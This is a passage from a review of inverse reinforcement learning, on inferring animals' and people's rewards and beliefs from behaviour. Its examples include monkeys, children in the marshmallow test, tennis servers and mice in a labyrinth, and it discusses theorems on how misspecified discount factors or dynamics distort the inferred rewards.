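The large reward gives more juice per second when w is 3 seconds (0.29 drops against 0.25), but the small reward appears to give more when w is 1 second (0.5 against 0.4). A monkey that underestimates the buffer will therefore choose the small reward, even though it cares only about the total amount of juice.

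An analyst could instead assume that the monkey understands the buffer and explain the same choice by discounting. The small reward is then better only if γ is greater than 2γ⁴, so γ must be below 0.79 per second. This means the juice would have to lose more than a fifth of its value every second. The analyst would therefore infer extreme impatience or none, depending on what they assume the monkey knows.

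Many other studies have found that animals ignore delays after a reward. *Rationalizing Decision-Making*, a review of research on choices over time, suggests that animals may be unable to learn these delays. Another review, *Time discounting and time preference in animals*, concludes that the standard tests may greatly overestimate how steeply animals discount. *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine* proposes that the monkeys make their mistake because they can't influence the outcome during the buffer, so it makes sense for them to pay less attention to it.

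The researchers inferred that the monkeys misjudged the buffer by assuming that monkeys want the most juice per second, so the choices alone do not prove the misjudgement. If the monkeys did misjudge the buffer, they should choose the large reward more often when the buffer is made easier to notice, whereas monkeys that were simply impatient would have no reason to change.

An experiment with rats counts against ignorance as a general explanation. In *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks*, eight rats collected rewards from a patch, with a delay of either 3 or 12 seconds after each reward, and decided when to move on to a new patch. A longer delay makes staying less worthwhile, so a rat that takes it into account should leave sooner. The rats left about 1.4 trials earlier with the 12-second delay. They stayed too long in both conditions, but they did not overstay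 by more when the delay was longer, as rats that underestimated the delay should have done. The sample is small, but the result suggests that whether animals take such delays into account depends on the species or the task.

People who give up waiting may also be acting on reasonable beliefs rather than impatience. In the marshmallow test, a child can have one treat now or two by waiting for an adult to come back. Many children start waiting and then give up, which psychologists generally see as a failure of self-control. McGuire and Kable argue in *Rational Temporal Predictions Can Underlie Apparent Failures to Delay Gratification* (2013) that giving up can be a sensible response to what someone believes about how long the wait will be.

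Suppose a child gets a reward of 1 from the second treat and loses 0.1 for each minute of waiting. The child thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the adult will return after one minute, and that otherwise the wait will be 20 minutes. The child should wait for the first minute, which subtracts only 0.1 and has an 80 per cent chance of bringing the treat. If the adult has not come back by then, the child should give up, because another 19 minutes would subtract 1.9, which is more than the treat is worth. Another child with the same rewards, who is sure that the adult will return within five minutes, should wait to the end.

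The first child changed plans because their estimate of the remaining wait changed, while their preferences stayed the same. The behavior resembles that of someone who joins a gym and then fails to exercise, a pattern that Skalse and Abate derive from hyperbolic discounting. An observer who assumed that the child knew when the adult would return would have to explain the change of plan by impatience or weak will.

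McGuire and Kable turned their idea into a simple model, which accounts for differences between individuals in the marshmallow test. This shows that beliefs about the wait could explain the children's behaviour, but not that the children had those beliefs. An experimenter could test the idea more directly by controlling the waiting times, letting people learn them from experience and seeing whether they adjust how long they wait accordingly.

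### Inferring beliefs and rewards together

Blanchard and colleagues assumed what the monkeys wanted and then estimated one of their beliefs. In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) estimate beliefs and rewards together, assuming that the agent acts rationally on a model of the world that may be wrong.

Their model is a *partially observable* Markov decision process, in which the agent cannot see the state directly and has to infer it from clues. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state and updates these by Bayes' rule as clues arrive. It then chooses by the softmax rule, but the long-run values now depend on its beliefs about the state rather than the state itself.

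Wu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated animal that looks for food in two boxes. Food appears in each box and disappears again at random, and a coloured light on the box roughly indicates whether there is food inside. The animal can press a button to open the box, walk towards the other one, or rest in the middle. It gains 1 for food and 0.2 for resting, and loses 0.3 for pressing the button and 0.2 for each of the two steps between the boxes. The researchers gave the animal mistaken beliefs about how quickly food appears and disappears.

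| Chance at each time step | True value | What the animal assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Food appears in box 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Food disappears from box 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Food appears in box 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Food disappears from box 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The animal also thought that the lights were slightly more informative than they really were.

These mistakes would mislead an analyst who assumed rational expectations. If we ignore the lights, then two steps after emptying box 1 the animal believes there is a 34 per cent chance of new food, while the true chance is 27 per cent. Suppose, for simplicity, that the animal presses the button as soon as the expected food is worth more than the effort. It will then press after two steps, because 0.34 is more than the effort of 0.3. An analyst who thought the animal knew the true chance would wrongly infer that the effort was less than 0.27.

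The method estimates the animal's beliefs and rewards by alternating between two steps. Starting from a guess about the animal's assumptions and costs, it infers what the animal probably believed at each moment, given the lights it saw and the actions it took. It then adjusts the guess to make those actions and changes of belief more probable. The fit improves with each round until it levels off, though a different guess might fit better. Wu and colleagues report that the method recovered both the simulated animal's mistaken assumptions and its rewards.

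This can work because the effort of pressing the button stays the same while the animal's beliefs keep changing with the colour of the lights and the time since it last opened each box. Its responses to these changes therefore contain information about its beliefs. Observations at the original fork cannot separate belief from desire because nothing there changes the animal's beliefs.

In return, the analyst has to assume that the animal understands how the task works, even if it gets the numbers wrong, and that it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The analyst also takes the discount factor as given and assumes that the experimenter sees the same clues as the animal. The researchers built their simulated animal to meet all these conditions. A real animal might forget when it last opened a box, and the method could then mistake poor memory for a belief about how fast food appears. Wu, Kwon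 and colleagues (2020) later showed how to look for the inferred beliefs in brain activity, which could provide a check, but they too used simulated animals.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) studied agents who can be both ignorant and inconsistent. In their examples, a person walks through a neighbourhood looking for somewhere to eat. The person may be wrong about which places are open, and may plan to eat a healthy meal but give in to temptation when passing a doughnut shop. Their method assigns a prior probability to each combination of tastes, beliefs and biases, and updates these probabilities based on the person's choices.

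The analyst therefore has to supply a list of possible biases and a prior probability for each combination of bias and reward. The prior matters most when two combinations predict the same behaviour, because no amount of data can then change their relative probability. At the fork, an analyst might initially think the animal is ten times as likely to be certain of the far food and value it at 1.23 as to doubt the food and value it at 2.47. That ratio would be the same after a million visits.

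### What tennis players believe

An analyst who is confident about what an agent wants can reverse the usual inference and work out what the agent believes. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues did this for professional tennis players in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (2024), using records of where they aimed their serves. They assumed a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, which is about as safe as an assumption about rewards can be. But as Rawat and Rust note, the inference also requires restrictions on the form the beliefs can take.

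A server can aim to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body, and good players mix all three to remain unpredictable. A server who wants to win should mix them only if they seem equally likely to succeed, and otherwise should use the best one more often. Anderson and colleagues estimated the real chances for ten pairings of top players, such as Nadal serving to Djokovic. They allowed the chances to depend on the score and on the direction of recent serves, because a player may find it easier to repeat a stroke. In nine of the ten pairings, they could then reject the claim that all three directions were equally likely to win the point, compared with only two pairings when they didn't allow for these effects.

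The researchers then asked what the servers must have believed for their choices to make sense. These beliefs depended on how far ahead the servers were looking. The table compares the share of service games that players won with the share they should have expected to win, given their inferred beliefs.

| Server and receiver | Games really won | Expected, if the server thinks only about the current point | Expected, if the server thinks about the whole game |
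|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal to Federer | 79% | 81% | 64% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72% | 72% | 58% |
| Agassi to Sampras | 87% | 85% | 72% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 83% | 85% | 80% |

Nadal was badly underestimating his chances against Federer if he was planning the whole game, but judged them about right if he was thinking only about the current point. So even when the reward is hardly in doubt, the inferred beliefs depend on the assumed planning horizon. The model in which the server plans the whole game fitted best for only one of the ten pairings. The model limited to the current point fitted best for four, and the model limited to the current serve for three. For the other two, a purely statistical description did better than any of these models.

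Anderson and colleagues concluded that servers lose games mainly because they misjudge their own and their opponents' strengths, not because they plan badly. They estimate that Nadal could raise his chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71 to 91.5 per cent by choosing better serve directions. The estimate assumes that Djokovic would not notice the change, although they expect a receiver eventually would.

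Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, used data from the same online project but made the opposite assumption, that players know the true chances and choose perfectly. Dupuy looked at how much risk servers take. A hard serve is more likely to win the point outright but also more likely to miss, while a safe serve more often leads to a rally. In the model, a player maximises

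(chance of winning the point) + (β − 1) · (chance of winning it in a rally)

A player with β equal to 1 cares only about winning, and one with β above 1 also prefers to win by a rally. Most players serve more cautiously than they would if they wanted only to win, so Dupuy infers that they enjoy rallies. The estimate of β was above 1 for 119 of 151 players, significantly so for 76, and significantly below 1 for only three. Without this taste for rallies, players' share of points won on their own serve would rise by about 0.4 percentage points, which would add about $33,000 to their expected prize money at the US Open.

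The two studies are compatible, because one is about the direction of serves and the other about their risk. But mistaken beliefs could also explain Dupuy's result. A player who slightly overestimates the danger of missing, or underestimates how often a hard serve wins the point, would serve too cautiously. Since this caution loses so few points, players could easily fail to notice the mistake.

Dupuy offers some independent evidence of a taste for rallies. Players often talk about enjoying the game, and top players spend about 90 per cent of their practice time on rallies, even though servers win about 45 per cent of their points with serves the opponent fails to return. But players might also practise rallies this much because they overestimate how much rallies matter. Researchers could follow Manski's proposal and ask players how often they expect each kind of serve to win the point, then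 compare the answers with the players' records.

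## How far a wrong assumption moves the inferred reward

No analyst's assumptions are exactly right, so it matters how much harm a small mistake does. At the fork with a near patch one step away and a far patch three steps away, suppose an animal splits its visits evenly. If its discount factor γ is 0.90 and the observer thinks it is 0.91, the far food's inferred worth falls from 1.23 times the near food's to 1.21 times. Few biologists would worry about that difference. But the observer has also assumed that only food carries reward, and without that restriction the same mistake about γ can lead to a reward under which nearly the opposite behaviour is best.

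### Measuring the error

*Misspecification* is a difference between the assumed process that turns rewards into behaviour and the real one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, treat each process as a function from rewards to policies. The analyst assumes the function f, while the agent's real function is g. If the agent's true reward is R, the analyst sees the policy g(R) and infers some reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R).

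The analyst's model f is *ε-robust* to misspecification with g if the inferred reward R′ is within a distance ε of the true reward R, whatever R is and whichever fitting reward the analyst picks as R′. The definition also requires that f can produce every policy g can, and that R′ would be within ε of R if f were correct.

Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards by comparing how they rank policies. The distance is 0 if both rewards put all possible policies in the same order, and 1 if they put them in exactly opposite orders. They use this measure because subtracting one reward from the other works poorly. Doubling every reward changes the numbers but not what the agent should do, while a reward of 0.001 for eating nuts is numerically close to a penalty of 0.001 but leads to the opposite behavior.

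To calculate it, they first remove any differences that don't affect the ranking, such as potential shaping, which moves reward from one step to another. They then scale both rewards to the same size and take half the straight-line distance between them. A reward that favours some policies over others is always 0.5 away from one that is indifferent to all of them. By this measure, an error of 0.5 is as bad as concluding that the agent doesn't care about anything. (Skalse and Abate describe rewards 0.5 apart as nearly unrelated, but by their own formula completely unrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart.)

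### Why a tiny error can matter

Skalse and Abate (2023) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an analyst who assumes the wrong discount factor or transition dynamics cannot be sure of inferring a reward whose optimal policies are correct. They presumed that a slight error in either would still leave the ranking of policies roughly right.

Skalse and Abate then proved that if the assumed discount factor γ differs from the agent's at all, the standard models are not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. This holds for optimal behaviour and both common versions of the softmax rule, in every environment where actions affect what happens next. They proved the same for errors in the assumed dynamics, even if the analyst is slightly wrong about only one action in one state.

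The reason for the result about γ is that shaping depends on the discount factor. An agent with discount factor γ₁ behaves the same whether or not we add γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to its reward, where Φ assigns a number to each state. For an agent with discount factor γ₂, the harmless addition is γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Subtracting the second from the first leaves

(γ₁ − γ₂) · Φ(s′)

which acts like a real reward for arriving at s′ when the discount factor is γ₂. With γ₁ = 0.90, γ₂ = 0.91 and Φ(s′) = 1,000, this spurious reward is −10. It shrinks as the error in γ shrinks, but we can always make it large again by choosing a larger Φ.

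The fork with berries on the left and nuts on the right, each one step away, shows the effect. The noise σ is 1.

| Reward hypothesis | Right path | Nuts | Berries | Goes right if γ = 0.90 | Goes right if γ = 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuts are better | 0 | 2 | 1 | 71% | 71% |
| The same reward, shaped with Φ = 1,000 at the nuts | 900 | −998 | 1 | 71% | 0.01% |

An animal with γ = 0.90 behaves the same under both rewards. An observer who assumes γ = 0.91 can explain the 71 per cent by a mild preference for nuts. If the animal has the second reward, that explanation fits its behaviour perfectly, even though the animal's true reward strongly favours going left at γ = 0.91.

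The figure of 0.5 comes from a pair of even stranger rewards. Suppose one animal gets 900 for taking the right path and −1,000 for eating the nuts, another gets −900 and 1,000, and neither gets a reward for anything else. At γ = 0.90 the right path is worth nothing overall to either animal, so both split their visits evenly. At γ = 0.91 the two rewards rank the policies in opposite orders, so the rewards are a distance of 1 apart. The observer sees the same even split from both animals, and no single reward can be closer than 0.5 to both of theirs.

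This example measures the distance using the observer's discount factor. If we use the animal's own discount factor instead, the worst case can arise even when the animal's reward is ordinary, because the observer may pick an extreme reward from the many that fit. The worst case therefore requires either an animal with a very odd reward or an observer who infers one. Choosing small, simple rewards helps keep the observer from inferring an odd reward, but it doesn't help when the animal's actual reward is odd.

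Errors in the assumed dynamics have a similar effect. Suppose an animal gains 100 when it finds food and loses 900 when it doesn't. A path leads to food on 91 per cent of trips, but the observer thinks the figure is 90 per cent. The observer would calculate the path's average value as 90 − 90 = 0, when it is actually 91 − 81 = 10.

That example works only if the reward depends on what happens after the action. Restricting the reward to states and actions would exclude it, but shaping can still cause errors because the average of Φ over the next states depends on the dynamics. With γ = 0.9 and Φ = 1,000 at one possible next state and 0 at the other, an error of one percentage point in the transition probabilities creates a spurious reward of 9.

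### Errors about noise

An analyst can be badly wrong about σ, the noise in the softmax rule, without changing how the inferred reward ranks policies. The policy depends only on the ratio of rewards to σ, so assuming twice the true noise makes the inferred rewards twice as large. Doubling every reward does not change the ranking, and the distance from the true reward is 0.

This is consistent with the earlier example, in which an animal took the near path on 60 per cent of visits and the far food seemed better than the near food with σ at 0.1 but worse with σ at 1. The ranking of the foods changed because the observer had fixed the near food's worth at 1, which prevented all the rewards from growing together. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* similarly requires, in its own version of the result, that the rescaled reward stay within any limit the analyst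 has set. Both inferred rewards also make the near path better than the far one, so they rank the policies at that fork identically. The distance between the rewards does not reflect which food the animal would choose if both were equally close.

Skalse and Abate also proved that an analyst who wrongly assumes the agent's noise follows the softmax rule will still find the right best policies if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. The analyst must also have the right discount factor and dynamics. This guarantee does not extend to an analyst who assumes perfectly optimal behaviour.

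Under the softmax assumption, a bias generally does little harm if the agent behaves like an unbiased softmax agent with a slightly different reward. A bias that changes behaviour only slightly can still do a lot of harm. If nuts are worth 0.001 more than berries, the animal goes right on 50.02 per cent of visits, and if they are worth 0.001 less, on 49.98 per cent. The two policies are almost identical, but the distance between the rewards is 1. This seems a harsh way to count errors, because it treats confusing two very slight preferences as the worst possible mistake.

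### Restricting the rewards

These results describe worst cases, and a single bad pair of rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that an analyst may be able to avoid these cases by restricting which rewards are possible. If only nuts and berries can carry reward, the shaped reward in the table is ruled out. An observer who assumes 0.91 instead of 0.90 then infers that nuts are worth 0.99 more than berries, when the true difference is 1. Limiting the size of the rewards would also help. If Φ could be no larger than 10, the spurious reward would be at most 0.1.

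Restricting the possible rewards helps only if the true reward is among those that remain. An observer who assumes the agent doesn't like the right path becomes less vulnerable to errors about discounting but more vulnerable to errors about reward features.

Skalse and Abate note that a wrong discount factor γ need not change the inferred best policies if only one transition in the environment carries reward, because discounting then doesn't affect which policies are best. This restriction is extreme, and most questions about what animals want involve more than one reward.

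### When better models give better rewards

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion by studying a narrower problem. They assumed that the reward has a known form with unknown parameters θ, and that enough is known to identify θ uniquely. They measured error as the squared difference between the true and inferred θ.

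They first showed that, for any set of recorded actions from a continuous range, there could be a person whose behaviour is almost exactly what the analyst expects but whose θ is very far from the inferred value. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and people with a higher θ prefer higher numbers. The only recorded choice is 1, so the analyst infers a high θ. But suppose that people with a very low θ greatly overvalue a tiny interval around exactly 1. The interval can be so narrow that this quirk hardly changes their overall behaviour, yet it makes a very low θ the best explanation of the recorded choice.

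Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to lie at precisely the recorded actions. They therefore looked at the average error over all the records a person might produce, and proved that

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) · D

where D measures how badly the analyst's model, given the true θ, predicts the person's actions. (D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted and actual probabilities match.) Under this bound, the inferred reward must approach the true one as D approaches zero.

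The bound requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards as θ changes, with a curvature of at least c everywhere. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as θ rises must not become more attractive again. Hong and colleagues found that this condition can fail even on a grid of nine squares, where going up is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

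Even when the condition holds, c can be very small for people who choose very consistently, which makes the guarantee weak. In a single choice between two actions, let θ be the difference in their values divided by σ. The curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of taking the better action. If θ could be as large as 5, c is at most 0.0066, and the bound allows a squared error of 300 times D.

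Hong and colleagues also proved limits on D itself. With |A| actions and a largest possible reward of R, an error in the discount factor gives

D ≤ 2|A|R · |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

With two actions, R = 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, the formula allows D to be as high as 4.4. D could be that high if the analyst's model predicted one action more than 99.99 per cent of the time for a person who split their choices evenly. The formula shows that D approaches zero as the error in γ does, but it does not rule out a large D when the error is 0.01.

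The experiments are more encouraging than the numbers in the bound. In three small grids, simulated people could take a longer, more dangerous route to a goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer square worth 1. Some underestimated their 30 per cent chance of slipping, and others were short-sighted. The analyst tried to infer the goal's worth while assuming that people had neither bias. Small differences between predicted and actual behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward. The same was true in a spacecraft-landing game, where the simulated people misjudged the engines or were still learning to play.

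Hong and colleagues then recorded ten real people playing the landing game. Many crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players and treated its policy as the true human behaviour. They started with a model of a near-optimal player and gradually mixed in the imitated policy. As the model came closer to the human policy, the error in the inferred position of the landing pad fell.

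Mixing in the correct answer is easier than improving a model one assumption at a time, because two errors can cancel. Suppose the animal that splits its visits between the near and far patches has a discount factor of 0.99 and thinks there is an 83 per cent chance of food at the far patch. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.90 and complete certainty infers the correct ratio of 1.23. If the observer corrects only the discount factor, the inferred ratio drops to 1.02. This is consistent with the bound, because the correction makes the model's predictions under the true reward worse. But the observer cannot calculate those predictions without knowing the true reward.

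Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume away the ambiguity of rewards, measure error by numerical differences that may not matter, and rely on a condition that is hard to interpret. These objections are fair, but the two sets of results don't contradict each other. A small error in γ can be disastrous when any reward is allowed, but may be almost harmless when only one or two parameters are unknown.

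### Treating biased people as rational

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied larger departures from rationality. They generated 20 random environments with ten states and two actions, and 64 possible reward functions for each. Their simulated people had biases such as optimism, an exaggerated sense of control, or a short planning horizon. A program used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each reward from up to 30 actions.

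The program did much worse when it modelled a biased person as rational apart from softmax noise than when it was given the bias. Sometimes it would have done better by ignoring the behaviour. The original fork shows how this can happen. Suppose the far food is worth twice the near food, but the animal looks only two steps ahead and so almost always goes to the near patch. An observer assumes an unlimited horizon, with γ at 0.9 and σ at 0.1, and initially thinks the far food is equally likely to be worth the same as the near food or twice as much. After one visit to the near patch, the observer gives the true answer a probability below half a per cent, and further visits lower it more.

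Chan and colleagues found that a rough model of the bias was often good enough. Inference usually improved a great deal when the program was given the type of bias but not its strength. Mistaking a short planning horizon for a low discount factor, or the reverse, also harmed inference less than assuming softmax rationality did.

A bias that the analyst understands can even make rewards easier to infer. In a driving simulation, a program had to infer which of four weights a driver gave to keeping up speed, given how far ahead the driver planned. For drivers who planned seven steps ahead, it typically gave the true weight a probability of 25 per cent, no better than guessing, because they merged into traffic in the same way whatever the weight. For drivers who planned only three steps ahead, it typically gave the true weight a probability of 50 per cent, because those who cared most about speed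 left the road to overtake.

### Real animals and people

Skalse and Abate's theorems show that large errors are possible, but not how often they occur. To estimate that, we would need to know which rewards real agents tend to have and how real behaviour departs from the models. A biologist can reasonably doubt that any animal gains 900 from walking down a path and loses 998 from eating nuts, but ruling out such extreme cases doesn't show that the remaining errors are small.

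The experiments give a better idea of typical errors, but only for biases the researchers chose and rewards they already knew. Even the ten people in the landing game pursued a goal the experimenters had set. Chan and colleagues say they used simulated people partly because nobody has direct access to a real person's reward, and even people's own reports of it need interpreting.

Real behaviour can also depend on circumstances that the model leaves out. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, points out that an inferred preference for staying at home may reflect childcare or a lack of accessible transport. Adjusting γ or σ would not correct that mistake. Researchers can still refit real data under different assumptions and see how much the inferred reward changes, as Kim and colleagues did for planning horizons, but this doesn't measure how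 far any of the models is from the truth.

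## One set of mouse trajectories, several inferred rewards

Researchers have inferred rewards from the same recordings of mice in a maze under several different sets of assumptions. Comparing the results can show which conclusions change with the assumptions, but not which analysis is correct, because nobody knows the mice's true rewards.

Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) recorded the trajectories for *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*. The maze starts at an entrance beside the mouse's home cage and splits in two six times, which gives 63 junctions and 64 dead ends. Two groups of ten mice moved freely among these 127 nodes in the dark for seven hours. The researchers had restricted one group's water, and those mice could drink at a port in one of the dead ends, at most once every 90 seconds. The other group had no water restriction and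 no port.

Within the first hour, the thirsty mice were taking the shortest path from the entrance to the port. They also wandered into parts of the maze that had no water, and Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that both thirst and curiosity drove the mice.

### Four ways for a reward to change

A mouse that runs to the port and then home passes the same junctions twice and behaves differently each time. If the state is just the mouse's current node, a single fixed reward can explain the difference only as noise. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, therefore let the reward change during a trip:

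r(s, t) = Σ αₖ(t) · uₖ(s)

Each uₖ is a *goal map*, which assigns a number to every node s, and αₖ(t) is the weight on that map at time t. The model favours weights that change slowly from one second to the next. Before fitting the model, the researchers used a clustering program to select similar trips, which left 200 by thirsty mice and 207 by the others. All the trips in a group share one schedule of weights.

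Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, reused the same trips but assumed that a mouse has one goal at a time and switches suddenly between goals. The data don't label the goals, so a program infers them from the moves. Suppose that at some junction a mouse heading for water turns left 90 per cent of the time, and a mouse heading home turns left 20 per cent of the time. If the two goals start out equally likely and the mouse turns left, the probability that it wants water rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82 per cent. The program calculates these probabilities for every step, taking neighbouring steps into account. It then refits the reward for each goal, weighting each step by its probabilities, and repeats the process.

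Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, divided the thirsty mice's records into 238 stretches of 500 steps to avoid relying on hand-picked trips, which lasted only about 20 steps. In their model, the chance of switching goals depends on where the mouse is, and the reward depends on both its current node and the previous one. They included the previous node because a mouse that has just drunk gains nothing by staying at an empty port.

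Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, divided the data in the same way but used a small neural network to infer the mouse's current goal from its whole path so far. The table compares the four analyses of the thirsty mice.

| Analysis | What carries reward | How the reward changes | Discount factor | Number of rewards | Held-out fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
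| Ashwood and colleagues | Nodes | Smoothly, on one schedule for all trips | Chosen by held-out fit | 2, where held-out fit levelled off | Better than two models with a fixed reward |
| Zhu and colleagues | Moves from each node | Suddenly | 0.99, set in advance | 2, by a criterion that penalises extra parameters | Better than the smooth model |
| Ke and colleagues | Nodes, given the previous node | Suddenly, depending on the node | Held fixed | 3, the best of 2 to 5 | −0.73 |
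| Sheng and colleagues | Moves from each node | Depending on the path so far | 0.97, set in advance | 3, for ease of interpretation and comparison | −0.65 |

The two numbers in the last column are the average log-likelihoods that Sheng and colleagues report. If they are natural logarithms per step, as seems likely, the models typically gave the mouse's actual move probabilities of 48 and 52 per cent. Choosing at random among the four actions (left, right, reverse and stay) would give 25 per cent.

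The four analyses also share several assumptions. They all treat the layout of the maze as known and use the softmax rule, although Zhu and colleagues and Sheng and colleagues calculate a state's value from the best action alone. In all four, the mouse plans as if its current goal will last forever. A mouse on its way to the port doesn't anticipate that it will soon want to go home, much as a naïve hyperbolic discounter doesn't anticipate giving up the gym. If real mice do plan for the trip back, all four analyses have the same error, and comparing them would not reveal it.

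Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, also inferred rewards from the maze data, but their analysis of what the mice wanted is not independent, because they took the division into water-seeking, home-seeking and exploration from an earlier method and treated the rewards inferred for these modes as the truth that their own method should recover. Their method builds each reward from 127 "motifs", reusable patterns that it learns from how moves lead from one node to another.

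One of their checks, a comparison with ideal maps drawn by hand, is still informative. The ideal maps put reward only at the port for water-seeking, only at the home cage for home-seeking, and the same small reward everywhere for exploration. Both the rewards they treated as true and the ones they recovered correlated with these maps at only about 0.4. The inferred rewards peaked in the right places but contained a lot besides water and home.

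### Where the analyses agree

All these analyses found that thirsty mice value the water port and the home cage. The two that used the selected trips also found that water matters more early in a trip and home matters more later. In Ashwood and colleagues' model, home starts to matter more after about six seconds. Ke and colleagues recovered both goals without giving the program either location, using stretches of data that did not have to begin at home.

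The mice that were not thirsty serve as a control. For them, the dead end that held water for the thirsty mice was like any other, and Ashwood and colleagues inferred a reward there almost identical to the average for the rest of the maze. The method could have failed this test, for example by inferring a high reward there because of the maze's shape.

Analysts used discount factors of 0.97 and 0.99, calculated value in different ways and divided the data differently, but they all reached the same main conclusion about water and home. This agreement is closer than one would expect from the theorems about misspecification, which show that a small error in the discount factor can produce a reward no better than one that is indifferent to everything. One reason is that the port is only six moves from the entrance, so a reward there keeps 94 per cent of its value at 0.99 and 83 per cent at 0.97.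 Another is that nobody inferred the enormous rewards and penalties that the worst cases require.

The analyses also agree on something easy to find. The mice repeatedly ran to two places, and counting their destinations would probably have identified both. The analyses are not fully independent either, because they come from three research groups whose models share many assumptions.

The researchers agree less about why mice go home. Ashwood and colleagues suggest fatigue and satiation, Zhu and colleagues call the goal "tired", and Wang and colleagues write that the mice return for shelter. A reward attached to the entrance fits all three explanations equally well.

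The analyses also agree that a single fixed reward predicts behaviour worse than a changing one. But this conclusion depends on leaving thirst and the port's timer out of the state. A mouse that always liked water equally would still leave after a drink, because the port then stays dry for up to 90 seconds. If the state included the time since the last drink, a fixed reward could explain at least some of these departures. An experimenter could test this by letting the port refill immediately. A mouse that had been leaving because the port was empty would then stay and drink, while one that no longer wanted water would leave as before.

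### How many goals

The number of goals depends much more on the analyst. Ashwood et al. and Zhu et al. found two in the thirsty mice, while Ke et al. and Sheng et al. found three, the third being exploration.

Part of the difference comes from the choice of data. The 200 selected trips contain about 4,000 decisions, compared with 119,000 in the 238 long stretches. A program that keeps only similar trips will tend to keep direct runs to the water and discard wandering, because wandering trips rarely resemble each other. When Ashwood and colleagues allowed a third goal map for the thirsty mice, it repeated the water map. This is reasonable evidence about the selected trips, but it doesn't show that thirsty mice never explore.

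The best number of goals depends on the model, even with the same data. Ke and colleagues tried two to five goals and found that three fit best. Sheng and colleagues tried one to six on the same 238 stretches, and the held-out fit improved with every addition, from −0.87 with one goal to −0.65 with three and −0.52 with six. They describe the fit as levelling off from four goals, although it kept improving by smaller amounts.

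They kept three goals because the task has only two obvious events, drinking and going home, which leaves exploration as the third goal. They also wanted their results to be comparable with those of Ke and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues made a similar choice in a separate experiment, in which nine mice learned which of two spouts gave water. Their statistical criterion allowed either two or three goals, and they chose three because the result made more biological sense.

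These choices are sensible, because a model with six unnamed goals would be hard to learn anything from. But when two papers both report three goals, their agreement results partly from these choices.

### Gradual or sudden change

Zhu and colleagues argue that mice switch goals suddenly. Their evidence is that their model predicted held-out moves better than Ashwood and colleagues' model, in which goals change smoothly. But the models also differ in other ways, some of which could explain the result.

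The smooth model assumes that every trip follows the same schedule, which might be why it fits worse. Suppose that on every trip the mouse switches abruptly from water to home, at a moment equally likely to fall anywhere in the first 12 seconds. After three seconds, the mouse still wants water on 75 per cent of trips, and after six seconds on half of them. A single schedule fitted to all the trips would therefore show a gradual change, even though every switch was abrupt. The goal probabilities that Zhu and colleagues inferred also change gradually when averaged over trips, although their model assumes sudden switches. So the smooth curves don't show that individual mice change smoothly.

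The reward features also differ. Zhu and colleagues assign reward to each move from each node, which allows a single reward to reproduce any set of turning probabilities, while Ashwood and colleagues assign it only to nodes, which rules out many of those sets. In a simulated grid, Zhu and colleagues' model outperformed Ashwood and colleagues' model even when both had a single, unchanging reward. Sudden switching can't explain that advantage, because neither model was switching. Zhu and colleagues attribute it to a better method of calculation, but the freedom to reward individual moves could also explain it.

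How often the mice appear to switch goals also depends on the model. In the full model from Ke and colleagues, visits to the port consistently come near the end of a water-seeking bout. When Ke and colleagues removed the memory of the previous node or the link between switching and location, the inferred goals switched rapidly, and some water-seeking bouts never reached the port. Sheng and colleagues penalized rapid switching in their maze analysis, so the long bouts they found are partly a result of those penalties.

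None of these papers fairly tests whether rewards change smoothly or suddenly. A fair test would give both models the same reward features and let each trip have its own timing.

### Exploration as a reward or as noise

For the mice that were not thirsty, Ashwood and colleagues inferred an "explore" map that gives reward to many nodes, especially one close to home, and makes home very unrewarding. They interpret it as a wish to leave home and venture into the maze. Zhu and colleagues found an "exploring" goal in the same trips, but at each step the mouse was more likely to abandon this goal than to keep it. A bout of exploring therefore lasts less than two steps on average, which is surprisingly short for an animal setting out to explore a maze.

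Explore maps are hard to interpret because a softmax agent that finds every node equally rewarding chooses at random, as does one that finds nothing rewarding. Wang and colleagues describe ideal exploration as a small, uniform reward, which predicts the same behaviour as aimless wandering. Sheng and colleagues found that their exploring mice had no dominant target and chose less decisively than in the other two modes, which also fits wandering.

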